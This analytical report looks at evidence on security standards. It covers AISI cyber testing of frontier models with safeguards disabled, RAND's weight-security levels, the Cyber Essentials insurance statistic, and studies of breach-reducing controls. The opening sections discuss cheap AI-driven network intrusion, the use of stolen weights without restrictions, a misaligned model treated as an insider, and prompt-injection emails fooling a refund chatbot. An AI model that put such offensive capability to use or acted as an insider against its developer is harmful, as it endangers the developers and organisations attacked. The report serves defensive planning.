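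The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that no security staff were watching and that the network was smaller than most corporate ones. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no passwords. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could get in from outside or go unnoticed by alert defenders.

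The setup error matters less for weight security than for most other uses of the test, because a dishonest employee, a hacked contractor, or an AI agent working inside the developer's network already starts with some access. At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access, and the SL5 standard treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider.

RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur would pay for five runs at the median cost. The amateur would still need a model without safeguards, and OpenAI reserves its more permissive version for approved users. An open-weight model with similar abilities would remove that obstacle. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but warned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps. Someone who stole the weights of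 a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could also use it without OpenAI's restrictions to attack another developer.

A developer planning for SL1 or SL2 should therefore expect skilled attackers with small budgets, at least after such models become freely available. These attackers could work through a network for hours and build new tools when the known ones fail, which is closer to what RAND expected of a criminal syndicate. At SL3, the main change is in the number of attacks, because a syndicate's $1 million would buy almost 6,000 runs.

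States already employ skilled hackers, so a model adds less to what they can do in any one operation. But RAND separates SL4 from SL5 largely by how often states can mount each kind of attack. It puts standard operations (SL4) at more than 100 a year and top-priority ones (SL5) at only a handful. If a shortage of experts limits the number of top-priority operations, cheap models would let a state run more of them. A developer at SL4 might then face attacks that RAND assigned to SL5.

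These changes apply only to attacks over a network. AISI's test involved no bribery, break-ins or tampered hardware, so it gives no evidence that those have become cheaper. RAND combines money, skill, staff and prior access in a single scale, which no longer works well when the price of one of them collapses. Requiring the network defenses at lower levels would make more sense than raising every requirement at once. RAND also warned against judging security by the price of an attack, since a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again. The $168 is likewise the price of using an existing tool, and excludes what OpenAI spent on creating the model.

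The most difficult targets still seem to be out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, though it solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals also seem slow to take advantage of these capabilities. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. When models reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, they mostly used basic means such as exposed passwords, which the measures at SL1 and SL2 are supposed to deal with.

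The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organizations that the risk has changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 recommendation that developers apply RAND's SL2 to models that greatly assist cyberattacks now looks too low. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and a thief who took such a model could use it to carry out skilled attacks for a few hundred dollars per operation.

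## Cyber Essentials in Britain and the figure of 92% fewer insurance claims

RAND defined its security levels by the attacker each one should stop, but nobody has published figures on whether developers who follow them suffer fewer thefts. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for ordinary IT security, also specifies which attacker it is meant to stop, and it has some outcome data because many of its members hold the same insurance policy. The best-known figure is that certified organizations make 92% fewer claims. The scheme probably prevents attacks, but that figure is an unreliable measure of how many.

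### Five controls and a stated attacker

The scheme began when CESG, a forerunner of the NCSC, investigated attacks on several large organizations. The attackers were capable but used fairly ordinary techniques, and CESG concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* explains that other experts then suggested many more controls. The agency asked whether each would make a tangible difference against someone attacking over the internet with publicly known tools. It also weighed the fact that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow, and it kept the original five.

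The Cyber Essentials controls are firewalls, secure configuration (such as changing default passwords), control over who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the online shop, they would help keep an intruder out of the customer database, but a malicious email could still fool the refund chatbot.

For the basic certificate, an organization fills in an online assessment, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also checks a sample of the organization's systems. Certificates last a year. Since October 2014, the government has required suppliers to hold one for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain technical services. Only 1.1% of applicants for the basic certificate fail, perhaps because most fix their problems before or during the assessment.

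### Where the 92% comes from

IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, announced the 92% figure in September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. A month later the cyber security minister, Clark, cited it at an anniversary event and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* repeated it. These are not independent findings. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the NCSC, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

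IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names AIG's British company as the insurer and Sutcliffe & Co. as the broker. The policy pays up to £25,000. To get it, an organization must have its headquarters in the UK, certify the whole organization, have a turnover below £20 million, and opt in. The data therefore probably exclude most large companies.

It is less clear who the certified organizations were compared with. Anne W mentions only organizations "without" certification. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that an earlier version of the statistic, 80% fewer claims, compared them with uncertified organizations that had the same policy. If the 92% has the same basis, the uncertified organizations presumably paid for a policy that the certified ones got free. Those that paid may have expected to need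 the insurance, and some that got it free may have forgotten they had it. Some certified organizations also told DSIT's evaluators that they already had larger policies, so they might claim on those instead. Each of these would lead certified organizations to make fewer claims than uncertified ones, even if certification prevented no attacks.

Neither Anne W nor the minister nor IASME's announcement gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions any adjustment for size, industry or earlier security. The counts matter because chance affects small numbers more. In groups of equal size, a 92% difference could come from 8 claims against 100 or from 2 against 25, and 2 against 25 would be compatible with a true difference of only about two-thirds.

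The figure has also risen quickly. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. The 80% figure, based on 2022 claims data, appeared in the next year's review, and the 92% figure followed in 2024. Certified firms' claims therefore fell from 40% of the comparison group's to 20% and then 8%. The same five controls are unlikely to have become that much more effective in two years, even with annual updates to the detailed requirements. Small numbers of claims or changes in who was compared seem more likely explanations.

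### What the government evaluation measured

DSIT published its evaluation on the day of the minister's speech. In it, DSIT used the older figure of 80% and called it "an indication" of the scheme's efficacy, which is fairer than calling it proof.

Pye Tait Consulting did the research for DSIT in late 2023. It surveyed 606 organizations that held a certificate (532) or had let one lapse (74), interviewed 33 of them and wrote three case studies. It also surveyed 516 organizations that had never been certified. Certification companies forwarded the survey to their own customers, so the 606 were not a random sample. Only 6% of the uncertified organizations that Pye Tait telephoned took part. Pye Tait weighted the uncertified group to resemble the 606 in organization size and location but couldn't match the two groups in detail.

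They also decided not to measure successful attacks, because many organizations rarely experience one and some don't report it, so most of the results are opinions. 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. But the never-certified organizations were about as confident in their security. The evaluation suggests that they were overconfident. That may well be true, but certified organizations can be overconfident too.

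Users' reports of what they did are more useful. One large business said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have monitored. About three-quarters of users said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls. Of 53 organizations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% (about 22) admitted that they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a certified management system does not guarantee basic safeguards.

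Among surveyed users, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. This is weak evidence against the scheme, since better monitoring can increase the number of incidents that users notice.

### How many attacks the controls could block

The government's claim that the controls block 99% of internet vulnerabilities comes from a study that assessed them on paper. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) assessed whether the five controls would prevent someone from exploiting each of 200 randomly sampled known software vulnerabilities. It concluded that the controls would fully mitigate 131 (65.5%), partly mitigate 61 and fail against 8. The 99% figure covers only the vulnerabilities relevant to the small firms interviewed for the study, and it counts partial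 mitigation as success. In 59 of the 61 partly mitigated cases, the firm would remain exposed until a supplier released a security update.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports the results for four of those firms in more detail. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully mitigate 95 of these, partly mitigate 40 and fail against 2. The researchers worked from interviews and reviews of each firm's network because a simulated attack might have disrupted its business.

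The 2015 study found that none of the vulnerabilities would be mitigated without the five controls, but few real companies lack all five. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported having all of them, far more than held a certificate, and many others presumably had some. The 2015 study also covers only remote attacks on software flaws, so it leaves out phishing and dishonest employees.

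*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used a security company's reports to reconstruct 45 real breaches step by step, including phishing and ransomware cases, and see where a control could have interrupted the attack. The five controls alone could have stopped 25 at the earliest stage. Stopping the other 20 would also have required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or monitoring. These judgments were made with hindsight, and the sample excludes attacks that failed, so 25 of 45 isn't the share of all attacks that the controls stop. Still, the study makes it plausible that the controls prevent a good number of real incidents.

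Both groups of researchers assume that the controls are in place and working, but a certificate may not establish that. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis, examined the scheme's questions and tests and concluded that neither level of certification could serve as an independent measure of assurance. It also notes high-profile breaches at organizations that held a certificate at the time.

### How selection could produce the 92%

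Even if the insurer counted everything correctly, the certified firms might have made fewer claims than uncertified firms without the scheme. Suppose uncertified firms make 100 claims per 10,000 policies and certified firms make 8. The scheme's effect is the difference between those 8 claims and the number the certified firms would have made without certification, which nobody can observe directly.

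| Claims the certified firms would have made without the scheme | Claims they made | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 95% |
| 100 | 8 | 92% |
| 25 | 8 | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% |

If the number is 25, the scheme prevents 17 of those 25 claims, and the other 75 claims in the gap reflect differences that existed before anyone joined. That 68% reduction would still be excellent for five basic controls. The first row is also possible, because a firm that handles sensitive government data may attract more attackers than a typical small business.

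Careful firms seem more likely to join Cyber Essentials. Users were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to follow ISO/IEC 27001 (26% against 11%). They also said they would largely have put each control in place without certification, rating this between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. They may overrate themselves, but if they are right, the controls could be very effective while the certificate adds little.

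On the other hand, 52% said they joined mainly because a contract or customer required it, and only 16% mainly wanted better security. Firms that join because they must are less likely to be unusually careful, though firms that win government contracts may be better run in other ways.

St James's Place, a British financial company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and it reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the company made the decision to seek certification, individual firms' enthusiasm affects this result less than it affects the insurance data. But the company published no comparison group, and it may have made other security improvements at the same time.

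A lottery would largely remove the problem. The government has paid for 554 small organizations in vulnerable sectors to get help and certification. If it had chosen them by lottery from eligible applicants, it could have compared them with the applicants who weren't chosen. With so few organizations, a moderate difference in insurance claims might not have been detectable, but testers could have checked how many controls each organization had in place a year later.

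### Who joins and who doesn't

The scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to IASME figures reported by DSIT. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, gives the share of employers with a certificate in the year to June 2026.

| Size of business | 2023 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 30.8% | 52% |
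| Medium (50–249) | 12.6% | 24% |
| Small (10–49) | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Micro (fewer than 10) | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The figures for micro businesses aren't comparable, because the 2023 figure includes millions of businesses with no employees. This is also why The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* could report in 2024 that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations were certified, although nearly a third of large businesses were.

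Small firms have less reason to join if their customers don't ask for a certificate. Government representatives and industry groups told DSIT's evaluators that the scheme is not widely discussed outside public contracts. Small firms also often lack IT staff, and some users complained about the cost of the necessary changes and the burden of renewing every year. Computer Weekly adds that the security industry gives small firms too little attention, and that many therefore think security is too complex for them.

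Certification doesn't always reduce paperwork either. Users who check their suppliers' security estimated that a basic certificate saves them an average of 58 minutes per supplier, but some certified suppliers said customers' questionnaires were no shorter. Joseph Jarnecki of the research institute RUSI told The Record that the government had relied on incentives without any penalties. He also doubted whether making the scheme compulsory would be worth the cost of enforcement.

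### What a similar scheme for AI would need

An AI version of Cyber Essentials would first have to define the attacker it is meant to stop. Cyber Essentials assumes someone who uses openly available tools and has no extensive specialist knowledge. That description covers more attacks now than in 2014, because AI models can supply much of the skill. A scheme for AI customer service agents could specify a stranger who has no login, can send any number of messages, and can use any publicly available model to write them.

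It would then need a few controls that a tester can check, far fewer than in the AI Controls Matrix. For the refund chatbot, these could be a restricted payment login, an enforced refund cap, human approval above the cap, and a switch that stops the agent within minutes. The tester could try to exceed the cap directly through the chatbot's login, without finding an email that fools the model.

Finally, the scheme would need claims data that outsiders can analyze. The company behind AIUC-1 insures AI agents, so it could collect this data. It would have to publish the number of policies and claims for certified and uncertified firms, along with the firms' sizes, what their agents can do, and when each firm was certified. If 1% of uncertified firms made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, an analyst would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the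 difference in one year. Firms that seek certification may already be more secure than others, so the insurer should also record which safeguards each firm had before it applied.

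## Studies of whether security controls and frameworks reduce breaches

The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials may partly reflect the kind of firm that joins the scheme, and any simple comparison of companies with and without security controls has the same weakness. Some researchers have used larger data sets or statistical corrections to better isolate cause and effect, and have found reasonable evidence for a few ordinary controls, such as installing security updates quickly. The evidence that whole frameworks prevent breaches is much weaker, and a widely quoted statistic about AI breaches does not by itself show an effect.

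### Why companies with more controls can have more breaches

Security controls can look harmful in a survey if firms add them in response to breaches. Suppose 100 firms have 10 controls each, attackers break into 20 of the firms during the year, and each of those 20 then adds five controls. A researcher who surveys all 100 firms in December will find that every firm with 15 controls had a breach and that no firm with 10 did.

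Differences between targets can produce the same pattern. A bank has more controls than a bakery, but it also attracts more attackers. Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing firms of similar size and industry. Timing is harder to account for, because surveys rarely record when a firm introduced each control.

### A government directive in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a mandatory survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics. Of the 2,500 private businesses with more than 10 employees that received it, 2,020 (81%) replied. Making the survey mandatory largely avoids the self-selection that weakens most surveys on AI security. The sample excluded finance, health, education and agriculture.

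Each firm reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Gandal and colleagues found that, among firms with similar characteristics, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of having handled an attack.

To correct for timing, they used an instrumental variable, which changes how many controls a firm has but affects attacks in no other way. Suppose a government chooses firms by lottery and sends them a security directive. A year later, these firms have two more controls on average than the others, and their breach rate is four percentage points lower. Each added control then accounts for a reduction of two points (4 ÷ 2). Firms' reasons for buying controls don't distort this result, because the lottery decided who received the directive.

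This calculation works only if the directive acts through the controls alone. If it also led managers to train their staff, and the training accounted for three of the four points, each control would account for only half a point.

The Israeli government issued its real directive in June 2017, about two years before the earliest attacks that firms could report in the survey. Among the 993 firms that knew about the directive, Gandal and colleagues compared those that said they had fully implemented it with the rest.

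| | Fully implemented the directive | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of measures, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Handled an attack in the past year | 42% | 49% |

In these raw figures, 1.1 extra measures are associated with a rate seven points lower, or about six points per measure. Adjusting for size, industry and internet use reduces the difference to 4.7 points per measure. Gandal and colleagues also estimated the effect of having all six basic measures: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

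| | Change in the chance of an attack before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional measure | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic measures | +9.5 points | −37.9 points |

The six basic measures reduce the calculated chance of an attack from 80% to 42% for a large firm with high revenue that sells online and uses cloud services.

The corrected estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one more measure runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about one (−4.7 ± 1.96 × 2.8). Both corrected results come from the same adjusted gap of 5.8 points between firms that implemented the directive and firms that didn't, so neither confirms the other. Dividing the gap by 1.24 extra measures gives 4.7 points, and dividing it by a 15.4-point higher chance of having all six basic measures gives 37.9.

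A more basic difficulty is that firms were not assigned at random to implement the directive but decided for themselves. Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's report that it implemented the directive, which is more than 140 pages long, as a sign of vigilance. They assume that vigilance reduces attacks only by leading firms to adopt more of the measures in the survey. This is hard to accept, because a vigilant firm may also configure its malware scanner better and react to warnings sooner, and a yes-or-no survey would not record either.

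Gandal and colleagues found that, among firms with all six basic measures, 47% of those that had implemented the directive had handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. They attribute this gap to timing, since the second group may have added its measures after an attack. But the gap would also appear if the first group used the same measures more carefully, and in that case the corrected estimates would overstate the effect of the measures themselves. Some firms may also have implemented the directive because of an earlier attack, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

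The survey also counted attacks that failed. In a draft of the study, Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2022) assumed that firms had "handled" an attack only if it succeeded, but they explain in the published version that the term includes attempts. Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm, so the study is better evidence about attacks that needed a response than about stolen data or money.

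### Security technology in American hospitals

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) proposes another reason why buying security might not reduce breaches. It distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which the hospital mainly wants to look responsible to regulators, patients or owners. A hospital that adopts encryption software symbolically, for example, could leave half its laptops unencrypted.

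Angst and colleagues matched records of more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of 10 security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Hospitals with more of these technologies had more breaches. This could be because hospitals bought the technologies after being breached. The main analysis used each hospital's average over the whole period, so the average used to predict a breach in 2006 included software bought in 2012. But the result was much the same when the researchers compared purchases in one year with breaches in later years.

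Their way of counting breaches may partly explain this. If a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most hospitals use a shared index of patients. They therefore found 515 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had earlier found 234 in the same databases. If large chains also buy more security technology, this method would link technology to breaches even if the technology had no effect at any hospital.

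Angst and colleagues could not observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In the group they called symbolic, the risk rose steeply, and it rose faster at hospitals with more technology. In the group they called substantive, it levelled off after 2006. The study can't prove that symbolic adoption leads to breaches, because it used hospitals' breaches to classify them as symbolic.

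Hospital characteristics that the model did not use for sorting give the labels some support. Angst and colleagues had predicted that smaller, older and for-profit hospitals would tend to adopt technology symbolically, and these hospitals were more common in the first group. They had predicted the same for teaching hospitals and were wrong. A stronger test would check whether each hospital's technology was switched on and whether anyone responded to its alerts.

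Gandal and colleagues report that, in Kwon and Johnson's study, hospitals that invested in security before they had a breach were less likely to have one later.

### What insurance claims suggest about single controls

Insurance brokers have better data on losses than most researchers do. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the brokerage group Marsh McLennan compared organizations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it calculated the share of organizations that reported a claim or possible claim, then divided the share among those without the control by the share among those with it. A ratio of 2 means that organizations without the control were twice as likely to report one.

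| Control | Ratio | Organizations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on the organization's systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
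| A target of patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result depends on very few organizations, because only 40 out of every 1,000 lacked software to enforce secure settings. Given Marsh McLennan's overall incident rate of 9.6%, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that about 45% of those 40 reported an incident, compared with 8% of the rest. A company without this software probably has many other security problems, which may explain part of the difference.

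The two results on patching also look like a selection effect. A one-week target for critical flaws had a lower ratio than a one-week target for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because only very diligent companies promise to fix the less serious flaws within a week, and diligent companies avoid claims in other ways too.

Organizations that required multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on administrators' accounts reported slightly more incidents, with a ratio of 0.85. This may be because larger or more attractive targets adopted the requirement more often, since an extra login step is very unlikely to attract hackers. Organizations that also required it for remote logins and for sensitive systems reported fewer incidents, with a ratio of 1.44 for the three requirements together.

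Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warns readers not to multiply the ratios. Multiplying the first three in the table would give a 36-fold reduction in incidents, which is misleading because the same organizations often have all three controls.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which announced an update, reports smaller differences. Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals don't keep intruders out, so the difference probably reflects other things these organizations do. Marsh's Tom Reagan similarly credits planning with encouraging better security in general.

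The update also covered software that detects and responds to attacks on individual computers. Breach risk was 10% lower for each additional 25% of an organization's computers that had the software. If these reductions compound, an organization with full coverage has about 34% less risk than one with none (1 − 0.9^4). This steady trend is more convincing than a yes-or-no comparison, but careful companies may install the software more widely and also have fewer breaches for other reasons.

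According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), nearly every organization now has multifactor authentication, so it no longer distinguishes one organization from another. A control can therefore fall in such a ranking because it has become universal, even if it works as well as before. Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) asked 30 practitioners to rate 20 common controls, and most rated every one as effective.

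### The controls with the most support

Woods and Seymour (2023) looked for controls that did well in several studies. Their review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, covers 18 studies of real organizations, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Attack surface management ranked first and patching speed second. An organization's attack surface is all the points where an intruder could try to get in. The online shop could reduce its attack surface by closing an unused remote login to the server that stores its orders.

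The second-place result comes largely from insurance data. In one insurer's figures, policyholders with a single unpatched critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software that its manufacturer no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Marsh took part in both studies that ranked patching speed as the second-best predictor of claims, so they are probably not independent. The review also includes the Israeli study and Marsh McLennan's 2023 report, so it shares their weaknesses.

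A company can reduce its attack surface by closing unused logins, but part of that surface comes from the size of its customer base, which it can't shrink just to become safer. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more.

Microsoft found that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of losing control of an individual account by 99%, but it was the weakest of the controls in Marsh McLennan's data on organizations. Both results could be correct, because if a company protects 99 of its 100 accounts, an attacker can still log in through the last one. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers.

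They conclude that how well an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, which fits the evidence. They also conclude that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, but this goes further than their evidence because they selected studies of controls, not of legal requirements. A law could also specify how well a control must be implemented, for instance by requiring multifactor authentication on every account.

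Few of the 18 studies could establish cause and effect, and none was a randomized trial. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure by scanning a company's network from outside, which favors attack surface and patching over internal controls. Companies that sell security or insurance produced most of the studies, but Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the top two controls are routine work by IT staff, which is harder to sell than a product.

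The data are also getting old. Woods and Seymour collected their industry studies in 2023, and Marsh McLennan's claims data end in 2021. By September 2026, Martin reported, software makers were issuing patches at record rates. A company that can install 50 patches a week and usually receives 40 could keep up. If the number doubled to 80, its backlog would grow by 30 a week and exceed 1,500 within a year, and the company would have to choose what to fix first.

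Patching speed could therefore become a better or worse predictor of breaches. Earlier research cited by Woods and Seymour found that attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, so choosing the right patches may come to matter more than average speed. Reducing the attack surface could also become relatively more valuable, since a company doesn't have to patch software it has removed.

### Whole frameworks

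A framework can recommend effective controls and still prevent few breaches, because many adopters already had those controls. Suppose a control halves a company's risk of a breach, and a framework raises the share of companies with that control from 60% to 70%. Total breaches would fall by only about 7%, from 70% to 65% of what they would be if no company had the control.

For example, firms that said they had fully implemented the Israeli directive had only about 1.2 more of the 20 measures than similar firms that had not. Their chance of having handled an attack was 5.8 percentage points lower than the other firms' 49%, a reduction of about an eighth. Even if the directive caused the whole difference, its effect was much smaller than the drop from 80% to 42% that Gandal and colleagues calculate for a large firm that adopts all six basic measures.

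*COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Tadesse, Walton and Zhang, 2026) found a more favorable result for the internal control framework from COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations. Companies use the framework mainly to make sure that their financial reports are reliable, but it also covers the IT systems behind those reports. Companies that adopted the 2013 version, an update of one from 1992, had a lower risk of a breach up to three years later.

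They also found evidence that the new version helped companies identify serious IT weaknesses before a breach occurred. A framework could plausibly prevent breaches this way. For example, if a review finds that former employees can still log in, the company can close their accounts before an attacker uses one. Measuring breaches after adoption also helps with the timing problem. But the result is an association, and companies that adopted the new version may already have had better managers or larger security budgets.

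Research on ISO/IEC 27001 is less clear. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators in which certification had mixed effects on technical security. They also cite one in which share prices did worse than expected after companies became compliant, but that result is better evidence of investors' views of the cost than of breaches.

Some recommendations in a framework may not help. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* gives the example of older NIST guidance that favored complex passwords and frequent changes. People who must change passwords frequently tend to choose predictable ones. The Israeli survey included a strong password policy among the six basic measures and gave periodic password changes as an example. A study that only counts controls gives a password-change rule the same weight as two-factor login.

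The Atlantic Council argues that the US government can't tell which security policies work because it lacks reliable data on harm. In 2024, the White House's cyber office said that outcome measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". The Atlantic Council wants companies to report the effects of incidents in a consistent way and a single federal body to publish the totals. Researchers could use such data to compare companies before and after they adopt a framework, if they also knew the adoption dates.

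### AI breaches and missing access controls

None of these studies compares AI incidents at organizations that follow OWASP's LLM list, the NIST AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 with incidents at organizations that don't. A figure in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) can be mistaken for such a comparison. The report covers 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. IBM (2025) said when announcing the results that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached".

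The 97% figure can't support that claim without the matching figure for organizations that had no AI breach. If 97% of them also lacked the controls, the controls would seem to make no difference. Thirteen percent of the 600 organizations, or 78, had an AI breach, and about 76 of those lacked the controls while about two had them. The table shows how the result would depend on how many of the other 522 had the controls.

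| Share of the other 522 that lacked AI access controls | AI breach rate without the controls | AI breach rate with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 14% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% | 11% |
| 99% | 13% | 28% |

The controls appear almost perfectly effective in the first row and harmful in the last. Each rate in the right-hand column is based on only two breached organizations, so the result would be uncertain even if the comparison figure were known exactly. Another 8% of the organizations did not know whether they had had an AI breach.

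AI access controls are probably rare everywhere, so the first row is unlikely. In the surveys of framework use, fewer than one in five respondents had broadly deployed runtime controls, and a similar share included agents' accounts in their access reviews. These questions differ from IBM's, but the answers suggest that most organizations without an AI breach also lacked proper access controls.

Hindsight may also have raised the 97% figure, because after an attacker has misused an AI system, its owner can hardly call the access controls "proper". Judgments of PCI DSS compliance made after a theft of card data have the same problem.

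IBM also reports that 63% of the breached organizations had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. In ISACA's poll from the same year, 72% of respondents had no formal, comprehensive AI policy. ISACA's criterion was stricter, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that breached organizations were less likely than others to have a policy.

One of IBM's results does have a comparison group. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of "shadow AI" (AI that employees use without approval) than at those with little or none. IBM compared the cost of breaches here, not how likely they were. Organization size could also explain some of the difference, because large organizations may have both more unapproved AI and more expensive breaches.

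The 2026 edition has the same limitation, since all 602 organizations in its sample had suffered breaches (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026) updates the 2025 figure of 97%. If about as many organizations had AI incidents as in 2025, the fall from 97% to 92% is within the margin of error. Alston & Bird reports that 68% of the breached organizations lacked policies to oversee AI use or manage shadow AI.

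A company with many AI systems could run a much better test. For example, a software firm with 200 customer service chatbots like the shop's could randomly choose 100, apply OWASP's advice on excessive agency to them, and then have outside testers attack all 200 in the same way. If the testers could trigger an improper refund in 50% of the unchanged chatbots and 30% of the others, 100 in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Random selection would rule out a selection effect, and the firm could apply the advice to the remaining chatbots as soon as the test ended.
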